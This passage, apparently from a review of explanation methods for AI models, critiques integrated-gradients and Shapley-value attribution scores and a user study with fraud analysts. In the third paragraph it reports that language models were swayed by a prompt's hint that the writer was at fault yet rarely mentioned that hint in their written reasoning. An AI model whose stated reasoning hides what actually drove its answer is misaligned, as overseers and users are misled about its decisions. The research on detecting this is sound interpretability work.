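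Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) partially checked integrated gradients in this way in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They studied what happens when a prompt about a moral dispute suggests that the person who wrote it is in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit a language model's internal activity so that its output would change as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They then used integrated gradients to divide the credit for this change among the edits, one for each token (a word or piece of text). To check the scores, they switched off one edit at a time and reran the rest of the model.

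Over ten edits per text, the median rank correlation between score and measured effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Using the size of each edit instead of its score gave 0.36 and 0.53. The scores clearly contain some information about effects. However, the ten edits were the five with the largest scores and five random ones. If all the effects have the same sign, a score that separates these two groups perfectly but orders each group at random has an average correlation of about 0.76. The results therefore don't show that integrated gradients can rank the important edits among themselves. They also concern edits made by an added module, not the words of the prompt.

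Im and colleagues treated the scores as hypotheses, which seems the right use for them. High scores often fell on the question itself and on filler such as line breaks. To test whether these positions mattered in the original model, the researchers ran it on one version of the prompt and copied its internal activity at those positions into a run on the other version. The copied activity carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, even though the models rarely mentioned the suggestion in their written reasoning.

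Another way to avoid odd texts is to replace a word instead of deleting it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a token by

A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator averages over every possible token in that position, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. This resembles the conditional value function and has the same drawback for causal questions. If the surrounding words make the token 99% certain, the original prompt makes up almost all of the average, so A can't exceed 0.01 even if changing the token would completely change the response.

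### How analysts respond to the scores

An attribution score can describe a model correctly and still not help the person reading it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested this with eight kinds of Shapley values and 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. In each of 3,735 reviews, a participant saw a case and the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of attributions, and decided whether the case was risky. The paper reports no reliable gain in accuracy from any of the eight kinds, but the results are uncertain enough that a moderate gain or loss remains possible.

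Confidence did change, and it rose most with conditional Shapley values, which can't be used to answer any of the three causal questions. With these values, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 58% higher than with no explanation. With marginal values, the estimated increase was only 11%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Scores that did well on deletion tests and similar measures were not rated clearer and did not make analysts more confident, which is a reason not to substitute such measures for user studies. But the participants only rated each explanation as clear or confusing. They were not asked what would happen to the prediction, or to the case, if a feature changed, so the study can't show how many of them read the scores as causes.
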